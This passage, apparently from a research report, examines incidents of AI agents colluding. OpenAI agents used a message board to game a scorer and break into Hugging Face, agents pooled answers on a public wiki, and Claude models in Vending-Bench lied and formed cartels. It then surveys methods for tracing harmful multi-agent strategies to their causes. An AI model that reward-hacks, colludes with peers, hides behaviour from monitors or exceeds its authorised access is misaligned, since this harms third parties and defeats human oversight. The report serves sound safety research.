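An unsolved task may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so some of these programs may be among the "solved" tasks.

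Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Because OpenAI set the limits, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the one between solved and unsolved tasks. But an agent that reasons for longer has more chances to come across the board, even if it is no more inclined to cheat.

Difficulty and working time are also hard to separate. An agent can stop once it solves its task, but may otherwise continue until it uses up its allowance. Part of the apparent effect of unsolved tasks may therefore come from the extra time agents spend on them. Stopping agents after the same amount of work on solvable and unsolvable tasks would show how much difficulty matters by itself.

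The agents' instructions also affected their behavior. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its public products. These preliminary experiments did not measure the use of message boards, but they show that a harmful tendency from training can depend heavily on the conditions in which a model runs.

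### What the chains of thought can show

OpenAI based its account on a retrospective review of the agents' chains of thought, actions and final outputs in millions of training and test attempts. It already knew from the incident what kinds of behaviour to look for. Such a review can uncover early examples of a behaviour, show when it became more common and sometimes reveal what an agent was trying to achieve.

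What an agent writes is less direct evidence of why training made the behaviour likely. An agent may write that another agent could have the missing file without showing whether the idea came from the collaboration tool, from human writing or from reasoning about the situation. OpenAI infers the tool's role from the resemblance between authorised and improvised collaboration. It does not report training the same model without the tool to see whether the message boards still appeared.

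The published trends also lack absolute rates, so readers cannot tell how common serious communication became. The communication trend comes from one training run at one company, which was investigating its own incident.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety assessment of that model, points out that a review of chains of thought misses any reasoning that a model does not write down. OpenAI describes its agents as very explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer, which makes these attempts easier to find, but the agents may have made others that they never mentioned.

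### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. All three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought.

Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

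| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents were apparently trying to improve their score. They had already found a way to work out the correct answers and could have passed by submitting them. The attack resulted partly from their mistaken belief that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers.

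Some agents put their own tasks at risk for the group by running experiments that could crash their environment or end their attempt, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. A wish for a better score does not easily explain this behavior. One coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent with a large allowance hesitated because it would lose its own chance, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

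Volunteers sometimes had little to lose. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in a forbidden way, and others were near the end of their allowance. At least one agent did not put the group first. It had proposed one type of experiment, but it removed its own version shortly before submitting its work because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

Even so, agents often shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any trying to free-ride on the others' work. However, a search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

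The investigation provides strong evidence of what happened on the board, since Wijk and colleagues could trace 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that posted them. Their account of motives is weaker. They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They also did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

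OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The most significant gap for the question of cause is that the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues did not test this explanation or verify the claims in OpenAI's own report.

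### Shared answers on a public wiki

Other investigators, who had no access to OpenAI, found a separate case. On collusion.wiki, they describe about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

The agents usually had to answer a series of five questions. In one case, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, and later only 65 seconds for a question it had not seen before. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that knew a question in advance had far more time to work on it.

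The agents began by posting useful links on 24 May. On 16 June, they started coordinating on a large scale, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They asked for answers, pooled results and tried to find out which questions were coming next.

The investigators have good reasons to attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents. Some agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. An OpenAI tool for reading web pages usually visited a page soon after an edit to it. Visitors from OpenAI's own network appeared on 21 June, and the agents' activity fell sharply the next day.

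The wiki case suggests that agents can start exchanging answers even when their tasks are solvable, because repeated questions and short deadlines can make sharing useful. It also shows that the behaviour was not limited to cybersecurity tests or to one software store.

The wiki provides less evidence about what training did. The investigators could read the agents' posts but not their chains of thought, and they do not know whether the agents were being trained or tested. They believe these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but the two groups could have shared a model or parts of their training. The wiki may therefore not be independent evidence of how easily such behaviour develops.

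### Joint training and its rivals

In interviews reported by Understanding AI in October 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue objectives together. Earlier reasoning models, he said, had learned to think alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed to default to working independently.

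Joint training may have contributed to this change by making the models more willing to collaborate, but Brown mainly attributes the improvement to models becoming more general and powerful. He was also describing collaboration that OpenAI wanted, so it remains unclear whether the same training leads agents to collaborate when they should work alone.

Ordinary reward hacking has the strongest direct evidence. It explains why agents with unsolved tasks dominated the board and why nearly all the agents in the sample sought information about the scorer. It also fits the rise in cheating during training. It does not by itself explain why agents helped others with different tasks or gave up their own remaining chances.

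Deference to peers could help explain this. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack were therefore not a typical sample of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. They may have followed their peers because the others' behaviour helped justify what they were already inclined to do.

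Another possibility is that the agents imitated human writing. They divided themselves into teams, appointed owners for shared projects and gave one another vetoes, much as people do at work. They could have learned these practices from text, along with the idea of leaving a note for a stranger. In laboratory studies, models have colluded without being trained together for the task. But if Brown is right about the earlier models, human text alone did not make those models eager to work with others.

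These explanations are compatible. Reward hacking could have given agents a reason to seek answers, and joint training could have made them quick to treat other agents as teammates. Once a board existed, messages from peers could have drawn in agents that would not have started one themselves. This combined explanation fits the evidence better than any one of them alone, but no one has tested how much joint training contributed.

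Comparing OpenAI with other companies could help test its explanation. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work with subagents too. If it does, the similar behaviour would be consistent with OpenAI's explanation but would not prove it. If it does not, such training cannot be necessary for unauthorised coordination.

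### OpenAI's changes to training

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training of the research model and models derived from it. For its other models, it plans to add material about unauthorised access and harm to third parties early in training. It will use additional reward models to penalise unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning, and will train agents to be more honest about their actions and less likely to exploit weaknesses in scoring.

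OpenAI also plans more training with other agents to make its models resistant to manipulation through unverified channels. It suspects that joint training caused the problem, but is keeping it and trying to change what agents learn from it. If serious misbehaviour appears during a training run, the company will use set thresholds to decide whether to stop the activity immediately, correct it during the run or wait until the next run.

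Automated monitors will read chains of thought during training and testing, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company has not yet reported whether the changes to training make unauthorised communication less common.

Anderson doubts that adding another language model as a grader will solve the problem. As long as the bad behaviour helps agents earn a high reward, training may teach them to hide it or to collude against the grader. Developers would avoid this particular pressure if they removed the behaviour's advantage, for example by repairing impossible tasks and not giving many agents the same questions.

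### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Training agents to resist manipulation can also have side effects. In Vending-Bench Arena, language models run competing simulated vending-machine businesses and try to make as much money as possible. According to Anderson, Claude models there lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

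Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, found a less complete change. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Andon Labs found no instances of the deceptive behaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also performed worse in the business simulations.

This is closer to an experiment than OpenAI's review was, because Anthropic changed the suspected cause and trained another model. A secondhand summary, *New Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Opus 4.8 was also easier to scam and weaker at negotiating with other agents. If that is accurate, it is further evidence that the change in training had an effect, since a model with less training against hostile agents should be easier to exploit.

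But it was not a controlled experiment. If Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, we cannot tell from the result which one mattered. The model also changed in other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes it as a general upgrade, released six weeks after Opus 4.7, that was smarter and could work on tasks for longer.

The new model may also have been better at recognising a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates this ability. Opus 4.6 had already shown signs of knowing the business was simulated, according to the fan site Claude World. A change in how models behave when they suspect a test could be mistaken for a change in their honesty.

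A better comparison would start from the same model and train four versions: one with both kinds of training, one with neither, and two with one kind each. Repeating each training run would show how much the results vary by chance. The opponents in training would also matter, because if Claude learned to resist hostile agents by facing fixed opponents, the lies came from training for competition, not from several agents learning together.

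The lies and the cartels may also have different causes. The lies were no longer evident after the training changed, so the earlier training is a plausible cause. The cartels became less common but persisted, so something else must have contributed to them, perhaps the same incentive to fix prices that sellers had in Anthropic's own market experiment.

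## How a harmful joint strategy is traced to its cause

Investigators have to run experiments to learn what the agents would have done under a different reward or with different partners, because records and chains of thought cannot show this. Some experiments need only frozen policies, while others require retraining the whole group, so it makes sense to run the frozen-policy experiments early.

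### Questions and tests

Before looking for a cause, investigators need a benchmark to judge the outcome against. For prices, this is the competitive price. In a social dilemma, it can be what the same agents earn when they share a reward. It also helps to check that the environment poses a dilemma, as Guo and colleagues did with Schelling diagrams.

The next step is to vary the random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance choices. If the harm appears in nearly every run whatever the seed, an unusual starting point cannot explain it. But a few runs are weak evidence. If none of ten runs produces the harm, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten runs in a row would all be free of harm 5% of the time.

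Each of the remaining tests changes one factor and holds the others fixed. If the harm persists, that factor was not necessary for it, and if the harm disappears, the other factors were not enough to produce it.

| Test | Informative result | What it rules out | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a benchmark | The outcome is no worse | A harm that needs explaining | Anthropic's matching prices may have been competitive |
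| Retrain with new seeds | The harm recurs in nearly every run | A freak start | Average prices were high across 1,024 separately seeded pairs |
| Retrain with a new reward | The harm disappears | The learner, environment and partners as sufficient causes | Agents cleaned the river once they shared rewards |
| Retrain with a new algorithm | The harm persists | A quirk of one algorithm | Q-learning, A3C and PPO all failed at games like Harvest or Cleanup |
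| Retrain in a new environment | The harm disappears | The reward rule and learner as sufficient causes | Apple gatherers fired least where apples were plentiful |
| Give frozen agents new partners | The harm collapses | A habit that works with any partner | Pricing agents fell back to nearly competitive prices |
| Search for a profitable deviation | One exists | Incentives alone holding the outcome in place | Most pricing agents could have earned more |
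| Change one agent's choices | The harm persists | That agent's choices as a necessary cause | Untrained reviewers accepted unchecked work even from partners that rejected theirs |

### Joint-policy correlation

Re-pairing agents has a standard form outside pricing too. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same two-player experiment several times with different seeds. They then let player 1 from each run play player 2 from every run, and entered the pair's average combined reward in a grid. The diagonal of the grid holds the partners that learned together. From the grid they calculated a proportional loss:

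loss = (average for partners trained together − average for partners trained apart) / average for partners trained together

This effect is called joint-policy correlation. In the laser-tag game, an agent earns a point by hitting its opponent twice with a beam, which sends the opponent to a new starting place. In the version of Gathering used, the agents only collect apples, and in Pathfind both agents score when both have reached their destinations.

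| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

Every pair had the same reward, algorithm and map, so the loss came from meeting an unfamiliar partner. The loss was greater on the larger map, where agents saw less of what was happening. When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against a mixture of policies instead of a single learning partner, the losses in laser tag fell to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the largest.

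To diagnose a harmful strategy, we can fill the grid with a measure of harm instead of reward. With the price index from the pricing audit, the loss is (0.669 − 0.134)/0.669, or 80%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso draw the same connection. They also found that 7.4% of the new pairings priced below the competitive level, which the average doesn't show.

A large loss shows that the behaviour depended on the pair, but not that the pair was colluding. Two agents that have learned a harmless convention, such as which side of a corridor to use, would also do worse with strangers. A small loss does not mean that the behaviour is safe either. In Gathering, the loss was tiny because each agent could collect apples without help, but a habit of attacking every stranger on sight might carry over to new partners just as well.

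### Melting Pot

Agents from another run of the same experiment may still resemble the original partners too closely. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built tests with unfamiliar agents that researchers had trained for the purpose. They give the example of a self-driving car maker that cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

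Each test combines a game that the agents know with a "background population" of frozen agents that they have never met. The agents under test, called the focal population, may practise the game as much as their designers like, but not with these strangers. A drop in their score therefore can't come from an unfamiliar map. The main score is the average return of the focal agents alone:

score = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ]

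Here m is the number of focal agents, E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected return, and cᵢ is 1 if player i is focal and 0 if it is a stranger.

Suppose a game has eight players. In "resident" mode, the agents being tested (the focal agents) are the majority, say six of the eight, and the test shows whether their way of cooperating still works with a few outsiders present. In "visitor" mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with other agents' conventions. In a "universalization" test, copies of one focal agent fill all eight places, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

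Making strangers is easier than making new games, because designers can train them on rewards that the focal agents never see. For instance, one of the strangers in Clean Up cleans the river only if others are cleaning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the original collection from 21 games and about 85 tests to more than 50 games and 250 tests, and added games in which players have different roles.

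The first experiments compared agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained on the group's average reward. In the Stag Hunt, two of the three algorithms reached similar training scores under either reward. With strangers, however, the agents trained on the group's reward did little better than agents moving at random. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them, a weakness that was not visible in the training scores. But in Clean Up, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random.

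The universalization test exposed another hidden dependence in a game about running chemical reactions. Agents trained with one algorithm did well with their training partners and with strangers, but badly with copies of themselves, because some had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

The main score leaves out the strangers, the agents from outside the trained group, so an agent that exploits them can score well. Leibo and colleagues also measured the strangers' average return and how equal their returns were. On average, strangers earned more alongside agents trained on the group's reward. These measures matter most for harmful strategies because they include the strangers' losses, but they still depend on which strangers the designers thought to include.

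### Does any agent gain by deviating?

If no agent can do better by changing its policy, the reward and the other agents' behaviour are enough to keep a harmful outcome in place. If an agent could do better and hasn't, something about its learning must be part of the explanation. Lanctot and colleagues measure this with NashConv, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching alone to a best response:

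NashConv = Σᵢ [ best return agent i could get against the others' current policies − its current return ]

NashConv shows whether an outcome is stable, not whether it is good. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation has a NashConv of 2, because either player could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Mutual defection has a NashConv of 0. In the stag hunt, NashConv is 0 whether both players hunt stag or both hunt hare.

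Calculating an exact best response is practical only in small games, such as the pricing market with its 225 states. In larger games, researchers freeze all the agents but one and train a new agent to replace that one. The new agent's gain is only a lower bound on the gain from the best deviation, which it may fail to find. Leibo and colleagues trained such agents, which they call exploiters, for up to a billion steps directly on the test scenarios. In some competitive games, the exploiters still scored below ordinary agents that had never seen those scenarios. The ordinary agents had learned gradually against opponents of their own level, while the exploiters faced strong opponents from the start. Failing to find a profitable deviation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

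### Which agent's choices mattered?

Tests on the whole group do not show which member did the damage. One way to find out is to replay the situation with one agent's action replaced and everything else the same. Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed for training teams, turn this idea into a number. If G is the team's reward, a is the combination of everyone's actions, a₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ is a default action such as standing still, agent i receives

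Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Agent i cannot affect the second term, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from teammates. In the earlier example, where a team's reward is the sum of independent contributions, an agent among 1,000 needed 8,000 trials of each action to tell two actions apart. With difference rewards it needs only 8 trials of each, the same as an agent working alone.

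An agent's difference reward measures how much its choice changed the team's reward, given what the others did. Suppose apples grow only if at least three agents clean a river, and the team earns 12 points if they grow and nothing otherwise. If exactly three agents clean, each has a difference reward of 12, because the apples would stop growing if that agent stopped. If four clean, each has a difference reward of 0, because the other three would be enough, although the apples still depend on cleaning. Difference rewards are therefore not shares of the team's reward, and with three cleaners they add up to 36, three times what the team earned.

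Designers need a simulator that can answer the what-if question. Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the simulator with a critic that learns to estimate the team's return. Their method, COMA, compares the action an agent took with the average over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by its policy:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) · Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′), summed over agent i's possible actions a′

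Here s is the state, oᵢ is what agent i has observed, and Q is the critic's estimate of the return. Suppose Q is 10 if an agent lifts a crate and 4 if it waits, given what its teammates are doing. If the agent lifts with probability 0.75, the average is 8.5. Subtracting that average gives lifting a credit of 1.5 and waiting a credit of −4.5.

Both methods were built to improve training, but after a failure they can also help investigators find the moments when one agent's choice made a large difference. To trace harm to outsiders, investigators would have to replace the team's reward with a measure of that harm, such as what customers lost. COMA's estimates may also be unreliable for actions that the agents rarely took, because its critic was trained on few examples of them.

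### Sharing responsibility for one harm

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened but for a person's act. This but-for test is the yes-or-no version of a difference reward, and it gives odd results when several agents contribute to the harm.

In the earlier example, one agent writes faulty software and the other writes tests that check nothing. The customer would have come to no harm if either had done its job, so each is fully responsible under the but-for test. The same test can also find no one responsible. Suppose two agents share an orchard, and each would strip the last apples from a patch, killing it, if the other didn't. Neither is responsible under the test, because changing one agent's behaviour would not have saved the patch.

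The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, always shares out the whole harm. It adds the agents' harmful choices one at a time and records how much harm each one adds. Each agent's share is its average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ harm once agent i is included − harm just before ]

In the software case, the second agent in either order adds the whole harm, while in the orchard the first agent does. Each agent comes first in one of the two orders, so averaging over them assigns each agent half the harm in both cases.

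| | But-for test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both agents | Each fully responsible | ½ each |
| Either agent is enough | Neither responsible | ½ each |

The Shapley value avoids the strange result in the orchard case, but it does not show how many agents must change to prevent the harm. Correcting one agent would have protected the software customer, while saving the apples requires changing both. The but-for test is therefore more useful for planning a repair, provided that investigators also try changing several agents together.

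Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation for 20 agents requires the harm for more than a million groups, so investigators would have to sample some of the orders. They must also decide what an agent does when its harmful choice is left out. In a market with two sellers, removing one creates a monopoly, but replacing it with a seller that charges the competitive price restores competition. The same seller could therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the comparison.

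### Harm that passes through other agents

In a long interaction, an agent may do most of its harm by changing what other agents do later. For example, the first note in OpenAI's software store did little harm until other agents replied.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou et al., 2024) defines a way to isolate the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen agents. The calculation has the chosen agents act as they would have if the action had been different, while everyone else acts as they would have without the change. The resulting shift in the outcome is the effect that passes through the chosen agents.

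In the pricing market, when one seller cuts its price for a single period, later profits change because the rival responds and because the first seller responds to the new prices. To isolate the effect of the rival's response, we would have the first seller charge what it would have charged without the cut, and the rival charge what it would have charged after the cut. This calculation is exact if the policies are frozen and demand has no randomness.

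Most other environments involve chance, and a log records only one of the possible sequences of events. Triantafyllou and colleagues give conditions under which an action's effect can still be worked out, and a method for estimating it by sampling. They tested the method in simulations, including one of sepsis treatment in which an action's effect depends on how another decision-maker responds. The method needs a causal model of the environment, which incident investigators seldom have.

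### Can language models find the fault?

Reading logs by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of language-model agents and asked three experts to mark the agent and step responsible for each failure. The experts together spent 84 hours on this, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake it noticed, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The averages below cover automatically generated teams and one hand-built team, with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the task.

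| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No method achieved both of the best scores, and the best one for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing. All three scored close to zero on the longest logs (93 to 130 steps). But when Zhang and colleagues pooled the hand-built team's failures, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. These methods may therefore help a designer decide which agent to improve, even if they are unreliable for a particular failure.

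Later methods do better. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer as a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on 2,500 failed runs with labelled errors. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then uses this map to trace mistakes, looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and selects up to four suspects. A language model judges whether correcting each suspect would have made the run succeed. On the same 184 failures, the system beat the previous best accuracy for steps by 3.45 percentage points for the hand-built team and 4.40 for the generated ones.

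The experts' labels are judgements too. Neither the experts nor the system by Liao and colleagues reran the team with the mistake corrected, so a high score means that the system agrees with the experts about what would probably have happened. When researchers plant errors themselves, they know the correct answer, but the planting can leave clues. *BLADE* (2026), which tests attribution on both natural and planted failures, first removes data that would reveal where the planted errors are.

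The definition of a decisive error also matters when either of two mistakes alone would cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues assume that later actions are adjusted to be correct, so they blame the earlier mistake. Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run unfold after the correction. If the second mistake would still happen, correcting either one alone would not prevent the failure, so neither counts as decisive, just as neither agent in the orchard is to blame under the but-for test.

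A larger limitation for harmful strategies is that these tools are designed to find mistakes by agents trying to complete a task, whereas colluding agents may complete theirs perfectly. Even when the tools correctly identify which agent failed and when, they do not explain why training made the failure likely.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

Transcripts miss whatever agents do not write down. Luo and colleagues cite several 2026 works on detecting collusion from transcripts or from activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell, say, colluding agents from honest ones. It typically multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

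A probe detects whatever distinguishes the colluding examples from the honest ones in its training data, which may not be collusion. If all the colluding examples contained secret messages, the probe could learn to recognise secrecy and miss agents that each break a rule without discussing it. A convincing test would therefore use new tasks, new models and new ways of colluding, along with honest teams that cooperate closely. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which outside investigators rarely have.

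Even a reliable probe would detect the behaviour without explaining it. Researchers could apply the probe to copies of the model saved during training to help date the start of a change, as they can by reviewing old transcripts. To test a suspected cause, they would still have to retrain the model without it.

### Why the reward is hard to isolate

The puzzle about shared blame applies to causes as well as agents. In the stag hunt where hunting hare always gives a reward of 3, the pair that settled on hare would have hunted stag with either a better starting point or averaged payoffs. The bad outcome therefore needed both the original reward and the unlucky start. Each cause is fully responsible under the but-for test and half responsible under the Shapley value. Neither method gives the reward a share of the blame that would hold in other settings.

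To find such interactions, experimenters must vary several causes together. Two versions each of the reward, algorithm, environment and partners give 16 combinations, or 160 training runs with ten seeds for each. Changing one factor at a time needs only 50 runs, including those of the original design, but can't show whether one factor's effect depends on another. In the first Melting Pot experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps, and Guo and colleagues report that training in such environments takes more than 1,000 processors or a long time. Their faster versions make a full comparison realistic for small games. No study discussed so far has attempted one with large language models.

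Retraining agents with a new reward also makes it hard to isolate the reward's effect, and cheaper computing would not solve this. The new reward changes what the agents do early in training, which changes what they experience and what their co-players learn in response, so by the end the partners differ as well as the reward. Past rewards can matter too, since Yasir and colleagues' agents kept hunting together after a temporary change in reward had ended.

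An experimenter can separate these effects by retraining a single agent under the new reward against frozen co-players from the original run, and then retraining everyone. In the stag hunt, suppose the new reward is the average of the two payoffs and the frozen partner always hunts hare. The retrained agent gets 1.5 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare, so it still hunts hare. If both agents learn under the new reward, each starting with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag, both come to hunt stag. Both tests are needed because an experimenter who ran only the first would conclude that the reward made no difference, and one who ran only the second would conclude that it was decisive.

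## Trials of reward shaping

Retraining agents under a new reward tests a diagnosis, and if the harm disappears, the new reward is also a possible remedy. Designers usually keep the original reward and add terms to steer what the agents learn. Some of these terms leave every equilibrium in place and affect only which one the agents reach. Others can remove a harmful equilibrium or create one.

### Shaping that keeps the equilibria

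Added rewards can backfire even with a single agent. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a seemingly reasonable bonus and learned to ride in a loop, collecting it repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some failures of shaping to the form of the added reward.

The safe form starts from a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

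F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. A designer might give states nearer the goal a higher potential. Riding towards the goal then earns a bonus, but riding away costs it again, so a loop brings no profit. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for one term:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

In potential-based shaping, the total added reward depends only on the starting state, so the policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

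Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. When the other agents' policies are fixed, the same cancellation applies to each shaped agent, so its best responses do not change. The equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) also proved this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*.

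Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach when a game has several, because it has the same effect as changing their initial estimates. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a Q-learner shaped with a potential Φ makes the same choices as an unshaped one whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents receive 10 if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is coordinating on either action. Devlin and Kudenko trained 100 pairs of agents for each design.

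| Added reward | What the pairs learned |
|---|---|
| None | Coordination in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours coordination | Coordination in 100% |
| Potential that favours miscoordination | The safe route, with coordination in 0% |
| Fixed bonuses that favour miscoordination | Miscoordination |

The bad potential made the result worse, but it could not make the agents settle on miscoordination, because miscoordination was not an equilibrium. The fixed bonuses could do so because they added 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for failing to coordinate. Miscoordination was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for coordination and 9 for the safe route. Pairs with the bad potential settled after 10,000 episodes, while unshaped pairs took 29,000, so fast learning did not indicate a good potential.

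If adding a potential to the reward removes a harmful outcome, the original reward already allowed a better one that the agents had failed to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, no potential can help agents that ignore earlier rounds, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the designer may have chosen a poor potential.

Designers also need to know something useful about good play. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* describes a simulated football exercise in which shaping encouraged teammates to keep a minimum distance apart or take on specific roles. The guarantee also depends on conditions, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that earlier proofs assume a state's potential stays the same. The theorems apply only to equilibria, and nearly all the frozen pricing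 pairs in the 2026 audit had stopped outside equilibrium. For such agents, a potential could raise or lower prices.

### Giving weight to a co-player's reward

To remove mutual defection as an equilibrium, designers have to change the game. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma learns from a mixture, with weight 1 − w on its own payoff and w on the other agent's. It then faces these values:

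| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 4w |
| **Defect** | 4 − 4w | 1 |

Once w exceeds 1/4, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Mixing also changes the learning gradient from −1, which pushed each agent towards defection, to 4w − 1. This is positive above the same threshold, so the agents learn to cooperate wherever they start.

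Reward exchange, which Guo and colleagues tested in nine games, applies this idea to larger groups. With two agents, w = 1/4 means that a co-player's point counts for a third as much as an agent's own. Guo and colleagues tried relative weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and looked for the smallest that achieved at least 95% of the best return in each game:

| Smallest sufficient weight | Games |
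|---|---|
| 0.25 | Coop Mining |
| 0.5 | Coins, Clean Up, Mushrooms, Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena |
| 0.75 | Harvest: Closed, Harvest: Partnership |
| 1 (common reward) | Harvest: Open, Gift Refinement |

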